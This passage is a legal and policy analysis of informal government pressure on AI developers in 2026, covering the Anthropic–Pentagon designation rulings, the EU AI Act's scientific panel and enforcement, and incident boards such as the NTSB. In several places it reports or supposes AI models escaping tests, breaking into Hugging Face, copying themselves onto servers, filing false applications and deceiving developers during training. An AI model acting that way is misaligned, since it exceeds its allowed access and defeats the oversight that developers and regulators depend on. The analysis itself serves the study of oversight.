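Courts mostly distinguish persuasion from coercion and treat retaliation as a separate claim. Warnings are also worth distinguishing, because an official can alarm a company without coercing it.

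| Kind of contact | What the official does | Test | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Gives reasons or makes a request | Can the company refuse without expecting the government to punish it? | An adviser asks a developer to delay a model and explains the risk |
| Warning | Points out a danger or an existing legal duty | Would the consequence follow from the facts or the law, whether or not the company pleased the official? | An FTC lawyer tells a developer that a false safety claim would be deceptive |
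| Threat | Links a penalty to refusal | Would a reasonable company conclude that officials will act against it if it refuses? | An official hints at an investigation unless a developer withdraws a critical report |
| Retaliation | Penalises a company after it has spoken | Was protected speech a substantial reason for the penalty, and would officials have acted without it? | An agency refuses a licence because a chief executive criticised the president |

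A warning starts to become a threat when the official controls the consequence and offers to withhold it in return for something. Vullo could lawfully have told Lloyd's that its policies broke New York law. The legal problem was her alleged offer to overlook some violations if Lloyd's cut its ties to the NRA.

### The factors applied to 2026

Three of the year's communications to AI developers raise the question of coercion in different ways: David Sacks's explanation of the export controls on Anthropic's models in June, the Super Intelligence Force's October demand for incident reports, and the NSA's reported request for a pause in cryptography research.

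| Factor | Sacks's post | Task force's statement | NSA's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and tone | Accused Anthropic of inconsistency but called the government's demand reasonable | Reporting is "not optional"; late notice "will not be tolerated" | Exact wording not public |
| Authority | None over export licences | None as a group, but one of its leaders chairs the FTC | No general power over private research |
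| Perception of a threat | Anthropic hurried to negotiate, but a binding Commerce order was already in force | No public evidence of how developers understood it | The companies publicly argued against slowing research |
| Adverse consequences | Described a restriction already in place and how to end it | None named | None reported |

Sacks's post looks weak as a threat because the Commerce Department had already imposed the penalty. His lack of formal authority would not be a complete defence after *Bantam Books*, but the post would be more useful as evidence of the government's motives. If Anthropic had challenged the export controls as retaliation, its lawyers could have quoted Sacks's complaints about how the company talked about Mythos, and the government's lawyers could have quoted his statement that the dispute was about a jailbreak. A judge might not have given either passage much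 weight, since Sacks presented the post as his own understanding.

The October statement comes closest to coercion, because its wording does not allow for refusal. It names no penalty, but neither *Bantam Books* nor *Vullo* requires officials to state one explicitly. A developer's main difficulty in challenging it would be that the task force was asking for more information, whereas both cases concerned officials who wanted to suppress speech.

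The NSA's request is the hardest to judge because its wording is not public. If the NSA attached a threat, the companies could have a stronger free speech claim than over either of the other communications, because cryptography researchers produce mathematical arguments and publish papers, which the First Amendment plainly protects.

### The FTC chairman's role

Andrew Ferguson's role as one of the task force's leaders particularly affects the second factor. Courts ask what a reasonable recipient would understand, and a developer already under FTC investigation will probably take a demand more seriously if the FTC's chairman is behind it. The Rhode Island commission had less direct power than Ferguson, since it could only recommend prosecution.

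His presence alone probably would not make the October statement an unlawful threat. The statement did not mention the FTC's investigation, which was already under way, or offer leniency in exchange for reports. If courts found coercion whenever an enforcement official joined a public appeal, an attorney general could hardly comment on any industry.

The case would be quite different if FTC lawyers began asking developers why they had not answered the task force, or if Ferguson offered to narrow a subpoena for a company that had answered. He could reduce suspicion by promising that the FTC would ignore a company's dealings with the task force when choosing its targets. He would lose little by making that promise unless he wanted developers to feel some pressure.

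### Whether a model is speech

The coercion cases protect speech, but most of what officials ask of developers concerns a product. An official who pressures a carmaker to recall a car does not normally raise a First Amendment problem. A developer relying on these cases must therefore show that the official's pressure affects its expression.

Releasing a model is the most disputed example. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which involved a professor who wanted to post encryption programs online despite export rules, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning fits model weights less well, since people do not read weights to learn each other's ideas. A developer could reply that it trains a model to refuse some requests and answer others in a certain way, much as an editor shapes a magazine.

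American courts have not settled whether the output of an AI system counts as speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts as expression. In a concurring opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether the same would be true if a company left the choice to an AI system. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbot was speech.

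A decision to withhold a model, or to limit what customers do with it, looks more like ordinary commercial conduct than speech. But companies often explain such decisions in public, and the explanation is speech even if the decision is not. An official can object to a company's refusal without violating the First Amendment, but can violate it by punishing the company for an essay defending the refusal. It can be very hard to tell which the official is doing.

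Reporting an incident is speech, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. Governments still require many industries to report facts, such as workplace injuries. Courts are more suspicious of laws that make a company describe its views on controversial subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A duty to report a factual incident, such as a model filing 20 visa applications, would be much easier to defend.

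A developer's best argument against the October demand would probably be that no statute authorised it, though it may be hard to get a court to hear that argument. The Administrative Procedure Act generally lets companies challenge only final agency action, and a request with no penalty attached is unlikely to qualify. A developer that wants to resist a private request to delay a product does not have much law to rely on until an official acts against it.

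### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, officials carried out their threat. The facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

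At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He threatened otherwise to designate it a supply-chain risk, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

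Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. The courts reached opposite results.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
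| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, because it trained Claude not to perform certain tasks |
| Reason for the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had notice and a hearing first | A chance to contest the decision afterwards was enough |
| Result | Mostly for Anthropic | For the Pentagon |

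District Judge Rita Lin applied a three-part test for retaliation. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech, not merely that it could have.

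Lin found direct evidence of motive in the Pentagon's papers. The whole rationale for the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, later a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. In it, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and warned that the company might disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it had no access to models once the Pentagon had deployed them, and the government produced no evidence against this. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

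Lin was not persuaded by the Pentagon's argument that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon praised Claude and gave the company a top secret facility clearance. Nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

The government has more latitude to restrict speech when it acts as an employer or customer. Lin held that a ban on all business with military contractors went far beyond a customer's choice, and that the measures would fail even under the more lenient test. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and buy from another supplier. At the hearing, she had asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

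The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took a much narrower view of the dispute. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. The Pentagon had never retaliated during years of such advocacy and kept negotiating after the company published essays on AI safety, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority also accepted the Pentagon's worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

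Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive conduct, as the verbs around it do. Under the majority's reading, she warned, a contractor that openly enforces lawful restrictions must accept the secretary's terms or risk being designated a national security threat. National Law Review adds that the reading could cover a software supplier that can cut off customers who do not pay.

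The two rulings are partly compatible. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from Pentagon systems and contract work. A dispute over contract terms could explain that exclusion, but it does not explain why agencies with no security role had to stop using Claude, or why a military supplier could not use it for unrelated business. Lin's finding of retaliation is most convincing for these broader measures.

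The courts conflict over the designation itself. The ultimatum of 24 February gives some support to the D.C. Circuit's view, because Hegseth demanded a signature and did not ask Amodei to stop writing essays. But the Pentagon later told Lin's court that it feared secret changes to Claude whatever contractual rights it had. If that was its concern, signing would not have removed the risk, and the ultimatum is hard to explain as a security measure.

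For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, while Lin's ruling blocks the broader measures. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026) reported that a Trump-aligned think tank had urged the judges to refuse. The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

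Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, criticises officials for publicly attacking a company while making weak claims about national security. The posts by Trump and Hegseth helped Anthropic in California, where Lin quoted them at length. Unfortunately, officials who want to avoid a retaliation claim may now apply pressure in private phone calls instead of public posts.

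### Arguments over informal threats

Legal scholars disagreed about such pressure well before the current disputes over AI. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, defended some of it in *Agency Threats* (2011). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When a technology or business model is new, regulators are very uncertain about the facts.
2. A formal rule made at that stage may rest on mistakes, and it is slow to make and slow to undo.
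3. Waiting is also costly, because companies build their products around practices that later become hard to change.
4. An agency can issue a threat quickly and revise or drop it as it learns more.
5. In a fast-moving industry, a threat can therefore be better than either a binding rule or inaction. The case for it weakens as the industry settles, and formal rules should then take over where the problem remains.

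Frontier AI fits the first three premises well. Models change within months, and Congress has not agreed on a general safety law. The fourth premise is more doubtful. The Commerce Department imposed its controls on Fable 5 in about a day but took 18 days to lift them. Officials may also find it embarrassing to withdraw a public threat, even after learning new information.

Wu's case also depends on companies being able to defy an official's threat. If a company refuses, the agency must drop the matter or use a formal power that a court can review. Anthropic refused in February and lost access to government work within days. It obtained an injunction after a month, but more than eight months after the designation the courts were still divided on whether the Pentagon had acted lawfully. A smaller developer might not have survived such a long dispute. Court review would be an even weaker check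 on an export control.

Derek Bambauer, another law professor, made the opposite case in *Against Jawboning* (2015). Jawboning is his term for informal enforcement, such as threats, at the edge of officials' authority or outside it. He was writing about internet companies that carry other people's content, and his argument has these main steps:

1. Officials turn to informal threats when their formal authority is weak or when the Constitution restricts it.
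2. Internet companies are easy to pressure, because any one user's content is worth little to them and a fight with the government is expensive.
3. When a company gives in, no court examines the demand and the public may think that the company made its own choice.
4. Officials can then achieve by pressure what the law would not let them order.
5. Jawboning is therefore generally illegitimate, and officials who want to restrict content should do so openly, under rules for which voters and courts can hold them to account.

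The second premise needs some adjustment for AI. A developer has more reason to resist than a platform does, because it may have spent billions of dollars on the model that officials want it to delay, while a platform loses almost nothing by deleting one user's post. But a developer also depends on the government in more ways. The third premise applies directly to the private requests of 2026, several of which became public only through leaks.

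Bambauer's objection seems stronger for requests that concern speech or that officials keep secret. Wu has a good point about emergencies, when a telephone call may be the only tool fast enough. His defence works best for an agency that makes its demand in public, has a statute to fall back on and follows with a formal rule within a reasonable time. The October statement was public, but the task force had no statute of its own to enforce it.

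Both scholars mostly discuss pressure by officials on companies. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, describe influence in the other direction. On 20 May 2026 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next day. The order disclaimed any mandatory authority, but a few last-minute calls were still enough to stop the signing, and Trump did not sign an order on frontier models until June. (Rozenshtein, a law professor, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.)

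This episode weakens a common defence of informal government, that it lets officials act quickly on expert advice. Who reaches the president last may matter more than how good the advice is. The First Amendment offers no remedy, because it protects a company's right to lobby the president. Publishing a record of the calls would help outsiders judge the decision, but it would not give them the same access to the president.

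### The bird flu papers

Advisers can also ask for secrecy in a way that outsiders can examine. In 2011, two research teams with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) found that they could make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*. The virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, though it rarely spread between people.

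The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal panel with no power over journals, reviewed both papers. In December 2011 it recommended that the teams publish their general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government passed this recommendation on to the authors and journals. The journals took it seriously but wanted a way for public health researchers to get the full papers. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such experiments, and the pause lasted about a year.

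The board changed its mind in March 2012, after Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers and the board heard new evidence. Fouchier's revision made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died. Officials had also failed to find a practical way to share the details only with people who needed them. The board unanimously supported publication of Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full within about three months.

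Some doubts remained about the reversal. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained to the NIH that the agenda and speakers at the March meeting had favoured publication. The researchers were also under some pressure, since they depended on the NIH for money.

Still, this request was much closer to persuasion than the October statement. The board asked about two papers and gave reasons that other scientists could dispute. It named no penalty, the journals kept the final decision, and the members voted again when the facts changed. The NSA's cryptography request concerned a similar danger, but nobody outside the government and the two companies can examine its reasons.

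The Dutch government, by contrast, used a formal power over the same research. It required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*. He objected that the rules should not cover basic research, but he applied and received the licence in April 2012.

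## Advisory bodies with a defined role in law

American advisers improvised their role in each incident of 2026 because no law set out when they should step in or who had to answer them. A few expert bodies do have a written mandate. The European Union's AI Act lets a panel of independent scientists formally warn the regulator about a dangerous model. In the United States, the Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major hacks under an executive order until January 2025, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated accidents under a statute since the 1960s.

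### Who sits on the EU's scientific panel

The EU's 2024 AI Act has special rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, including the American frontier developers that sell in Europe. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces those rules through its AI Office. Under Article 68 of the Act, a scientific panel advises the office. The Commission chooses the panel's members for their technical expertise. They must be independent of all AI providers, take no instructions from anyone, and declare their interests publicly.

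*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the detailed rules for membership. The European Commission recruits members through an open call and may appoint up to 60 people for renewable two-year terms. Members cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. At least four-fifths of them must come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Each of these countries should have at least one member, if a qualified person applies, and no more than three.

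Before the panel existed, Zenner (2025) criticised these national quotas in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, doubting that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply an expert on the most advanced AI. Zenner also wanted more people with experience of testing companies' models from the outside. The Commission announced the 60 experts it had chosen on 1 June 2026, nearly a year after opening the call, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

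The list of members on the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page partly meets Zenner's wish. It includes Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the field, and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the testing organisation Apollo Research, as well as one member each from Malta and Cyprus. Most members are academics. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher on AI risk.

Mark Zuckerberg and Sergey Brin, who were among PCAST's first members, could not sit on the European panel. The EU has therefore avoided the conflict of interest that critics see in the American council, but few of the panel's experts will know what currently happens inside a frontier developer.

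The panel also depends a good deal on the AI Office, which it advises. The office runs the panel's secretariat jointly with the Commission's research service, and members are paid only for tasks the office requests. They may prepare a warning on their own initiative at any time, but apparently without pay.

### Qualified alerts

The panel's most distinctive power is to send the AI Office a qualified alert, a reasoned warning about a particular model. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 90*, it may do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". Developers of models that meet those conditions have extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model meets the conditions if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a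 tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

An alert has to name a contact at the provider, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The panel can act before anyone is hurt, far earlier than a developer would have to report under the American state laws. But the risk has to be at Union level, and a risk to one city would not be enough. If a model filed 30 false complaints with a housing agency in Lyon, the panel could hardly call that a Union-level risk, though it could cite the episode as evidence that a developer could not confine its models to a test.

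A majority of the panel's members must support an alert, which means 31 votes on a full panel. Those votes could be hard to get quickly from part-time experts in more than 30 countries. The panel's rules may provide for a silence procedure, in which members who do not object count as agreeing, but it is unclear from the regulation whether the panel could use it for alerts.

The AI Office must process a complete alert within two weeks and decide whether to use its powers over the provider or close the alert. It must give the panel reasons when it refuses a request for a developer's documents. The regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert, so the panel could warn of a serious danger and be told only that the alert was closed.

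Getting evidence may be the hardest part of issuing an alert. The panel cannot demand anything from a developer and has to ask the Commission to do so. The request must come from a rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, with the support of at least a third of the panel. The rapporteur must show that the task would be impossible without the information. If the office agrees, only the rapporteur and two contributors may see the documents, so the other members would have to vote on an alert based largely on their colleagues' account.

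A hypothetical case shows how these rules could interact. On 1 March 2027 a developer discloses that a model has copied itself onto servers in three EU countries. A panel member drafts an alert, and 31 members approve it on 10 March. The AI Office normally has until 24 March to decide. But on 20 March it asks for the server logs, and the alert counts as incomplete until the panel supplies them. The panel doesn't have the logs, so it asks the same office to get them from the developer. The office may take two more weeks to consider that request before it contacts the developer.

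An office that took such an alert seriously would probably demand the logs itself. The procedure would cause trouble only if the office was reluctant to act, which is also when an independent alert would be most useful.

The public may not learn of an alert. The Commission must publish the members' names and declarations, the conclusions of any hearings, and the panel's opinions and recommendations, except for trade secrets and other sensitive material. Alerts are not explicitly listed. One might count as an opinion, since alerting the office is among the panel's legal tasks, but the Commission could withhold much of a warning about an unreleased model.

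### What the AI Office can do next

The European Commission's online edition of the Act sets out the office's powers in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*. They form a rough sequence:

1. The Commission can ask a provider for its technical documentation and any other information needed to assess whether it is complying with the Act.
2. The office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient, or in order to investigate a systemic risk, "in particular following a qualified alert". It can appoint members of the panel to run the tests.
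3. The Commission can ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk about which an evaluation has raised serious concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules or fails to comply with one of these requests. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

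The Act words the first three steps as requests, but a provider that refuses one risks the fine. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) estimates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

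The European Commission's power to evaluate AI models has no equivalent in American federal law. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets the Commission ask for the source code, the model's weights and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers did. A provider may object that a tester is not independent, and the Commission must look at the tester's contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

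The same regulation lets the Commission take emergency action to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests. The Commission needs evidence that appears at first sight to show a breach of the Act. The US Commerce Department did not need such evidence to force Fable 5 offline in June.

Developers have one reason to complain about fairness, which is that their right of access covers the documents the Commission cites against them but not the panel's internal documents or correspondence. A developer might therefore spend months answering a case without having read the alert that started it.

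Under Article 93, the AI Office can also hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before asking for any measures. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and end the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle in the same way. No American statute made the promises Anthropic gave the Commerce Department in June binding.

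The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, a package the Commission had proposed largely to delay the rules on high-risk AI systems. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July shows no changes to the four articles above. But the package did add to the work of the AI Office, which now also supervises many AI systems that model providers build on their own models. Christoph describes the unit for the most powerful models as small and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

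### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

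Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of questions. One set went to some of the most advanced developers and covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

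OpenAI and Anthropic had already briefed the Commission on their models' break-ins at the end of July, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The office sent both companies more specific questions on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen explained the reasons in Lisbon. She told reporters that the companies had been reporting incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It now wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

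Her remarks suggest that even with a legal duty to report, a regulator gets incomplete information if developers are slow to notice incidents. The Commission could still ask follow-up questions under threat of a fine, which the Super Intelligence Force cannot do.

The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss models that had escaped control, whether people can still monitor how models reason, and AI systems that improve themselves. No qualified alert appears on the Commission's page about the panel, last updated on 5 November. The panel may have sent one privately, since the Commission probably would not have to announce it. The office was already questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, which did not require an alert.

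Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. Bloomberg noted that the cases could increase tension with President Trump, who has accused the EU of targeting American companies. If such pressure made the Commission hesitate, a majority of the panel could at least force the office to decide.

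Any case will face a dispute over whether the Act covers the incidents, which lawyers already disagree about, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test. But providers of models with systemic risk must assess the risks of developing them, and people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the breaches could count as a failure to do so. Their reading seems better, because a duty to assess development risks would mean very little if the Act did not cover any development before release.

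### The Cyber Safety Review Board and Microsoft

President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in May 2021 to investigate major hacks and recommend improvements. Its members were senior officials and private-sector security experts. Lewis Silkin's *US Cyber Safety Review Board recommends specific actions* calls it a public-private partnership. The board was to meet after the most serious cyber incidents, or whenever the president or the homeland security secretary asked.

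The order's first assignment to the board was to review the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian intelligence entered federal agencies' networks through a software update. The board never did. It first reviewed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and then studied a group of young hackers called Lapsus$. Evidently, the board could leave an incident named in a presidential order unreviewed if nobody insisted on a review.

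The board's third and best-known review concerned Microsoft. In May and June 2023 hackers linked to China broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to IT Brew's *Microsoft email intrusion should never have happened* (2024). They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to Urgent Communications' *Microsoft Exchange state-linked hack entirely preventable, cyber review board finds*. The hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge the digital passes that let users into their accounts. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and should have retired it years before the attack.

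The board had no subpoena power. The Biden administration asked Congress to grant it that power in 2023, but Congress did not. The board therefore relied on interviews and on data that 20 organisations and experts supplied voluntarily, including security companies, researchers and several of the victims. Microsoft cooperated, and the board also asked other cloud companies how they protected their keys, so it could compare Microsoft with its competitors without having to accept the company's own view of normal practice.

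The victims' evidence was particularly useful. The State Department discovered the intrusion using detailed activity logs, which Microsoft sold at the time as a premium feature, and told the company. Without that discovery, Microsoft would have had little to investigate.

The Cyber Safety Review Board found in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, as quoted by Schneier (2024) in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*. The board based these findings partly on a series of avoidable errors at the company.

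The board also got Microsoft to correct a public statement. In September 2023 the company had published a likely explanation of how the hackers got the key. By November it had admitted to the board that the post was inaccurate, but it corrected the post only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key. A subpoena could not have produced an answer the company did not have, though it might have revealed the error sooner.

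The board urged Microsoft to publish a plan, with dates, for fundamental security reforms. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. It also addressed the weakness the hackers had used by moving its signing keys into dedicated hardware that replaces them automatically.

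It is harder to say how much of this the board caused. Microsoft launched its main reform programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, during the inquiry but months before the report. A second serious hack, by Russian intelligence, became public in January 2024 and would have pushed the company in the same direction. Only days after the report came out, board member Robert Joyce wrote of "significant effort by Microsoft" (Joyce 2024, *Cyber Safety Review Board*). The report probably made the programme larger and gave Congress a standard to hold the company to.

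The Department of Homeland Security dismissed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025, along with the members of its other advisory committees. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had penetrated several American telephone companies, and never finished the inquiry. Dismissing the board's members required no court ruling or vote in Congress because the board had no statute of its own.

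### The transport safety model

The National Transportation Safety Board determines the probable causes of transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent similar ones. It has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and a permanent staff of investigators. It can subpoena witnesses and records and inspect wreckage, but it cannot make anyone adopt its recommendations.

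The model also depends on two other rules. The transportation secretary must respond in writing within 90 days to each recommendation made to the department and give reasons for any refusal. Nobody may use the board's accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies less reason to dispute its conclusions.

The NTSB also uses the expertise of companies under investigation. An aircraft maker or airline can join an inquiry as a "party" and contribute engineers to help establish the facts. Lawyers and insurers cannot take part, and the board's own staff write the analysis.

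A recent inquiry shows the reach and limits of this system. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. In March the NTSB issued urgent recommendations about the local airspace, and it says the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. That summer it questioned witnesses for 33 hours over three days. Its final report contains 74 findings and 50 recommendations (NTSB, 2026). The board's chairwoman blamed inaction by government agencies, among other failures, as Versprille (2026) reported in *NTSB Cites 'Systemic' Flaws in Deadly D.C. Mid-Air Collision*.

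Congress then considered the ALERT Act, which was supposed to put the lessons into practice. In February 2026 the board wrote to lawmakers that the bill left out many of its recommendations, including a requirement for collision-warning technology, according to an NTSB (2026) news release. The bill's sponsors met the board and revised the text within a month. The NTSB could not vote on the bill or veto it, but its recommendations were public and specific, so lawmakers could not easily claim to have followed them when they had not.

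### An incident review board for AI

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed an AI version, a National Algorithms Safety Board, in 2016. OODA Loop's *Is It Time for an AI NTSB?* (2023) called it surprising that the model had gained so little support in Washington, and suggested that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, might do part of the job. The database can reveal patterns, but its editors work mostly from press reports and cannot demand a developer's logs.

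The idea has not moved much closer to law since. None of the main federal proposals of 2026 centers on a body that would investigate incidents and publish their causes.

The July breach of Hugging Face would have been a good case for such a body to investigate. Investigators could have asked how OpenAI's models got out of the test, why Hugging Face noticed the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it, and whether other developers used the same kind of test environment. The third question may be the most useful for preventing another breach, and neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could answer it.

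Companies might refuse to cooperate with a board that has no subpoena power. Microsoft had strong reasons to help the cyber board because it was a major supplier to a government whose emails it had lost, and the State Department had its own logs. Hugging Face could have supplied similar evidence against OpenAI. But in many AI incidents, nobody outside the developer holds a record. For example, if a model deceives its developer during training, there is no victim to interview, and a board without subpoenas would see only what the developer chose to show it. The EU lets experts ask a regulator to compel the evidence. This keeps coercive power away from the experts, but it also lets the regulator decide what they see.

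Classified material need not prevent a board from publishing a useful account. The cyber board described Microsoft's mistakes in detail, even though the case involved Chinese espionage against a cabinet secretary. Its members included officials with security clearances, who could read material that outsiders could not. An AI board could explain why a safeguard failed without describing the technique that defeated it. It would find it harder to review the government's own conduct. A board inside the executive branch might prefer to avoid asking whether the Commerce Department had a technical assessment of Fable 5 before restricting it. The NTSB, which is independent of the agencies it reviews, openly criticised them over the Washington collision.

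The third common objection is that the people who understand frontier models tend to work for the developers. If a board with an OpenAI employee on it investigated Anthropic, it would probably be suspected of bias, and Anthropic would hesitate to show it anything valuable. The cyber board faced a similar conflict in the Microsoft inquiry. Its deputy chair, Heather Adkins, worked for Google, and Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, replaced her as acting deputy chair for that review. Replacing members case by case would be harder in AI, because a handful of developers compete in almost everything.

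A ban on current employees of AI developers appears workable, since the Commission found 60 experts without such ties for the EU panel. Companies could then contribute engineers to an inquiry as parties, as they do in aviation, without having a say over the conclusions.

### Trigger, evidence, reply and publication

| | EU scientific panel | Cyber Safety Review Board | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Majority vote on suspicion of an EU-wide risk | A very serious incident, or a request from the president or homeland security secretary | Statute requires investigation of civil aviation accidents and some others |
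| Access to evidence | Through the Commission, if it agrees | Voluntary | Subpoenas and inspections |
| Duty to reply | AI Office must decide within two weeks; no duty to explain closing an alert | None | Transportation secretary must give reasons within 90 days |
| Publication | Opinions, without confidential material; unclear for alerts | Published all three completed reviews | Findings and recommendations |
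| Legal basis | EU legislation | Executive order | Act of Congress |

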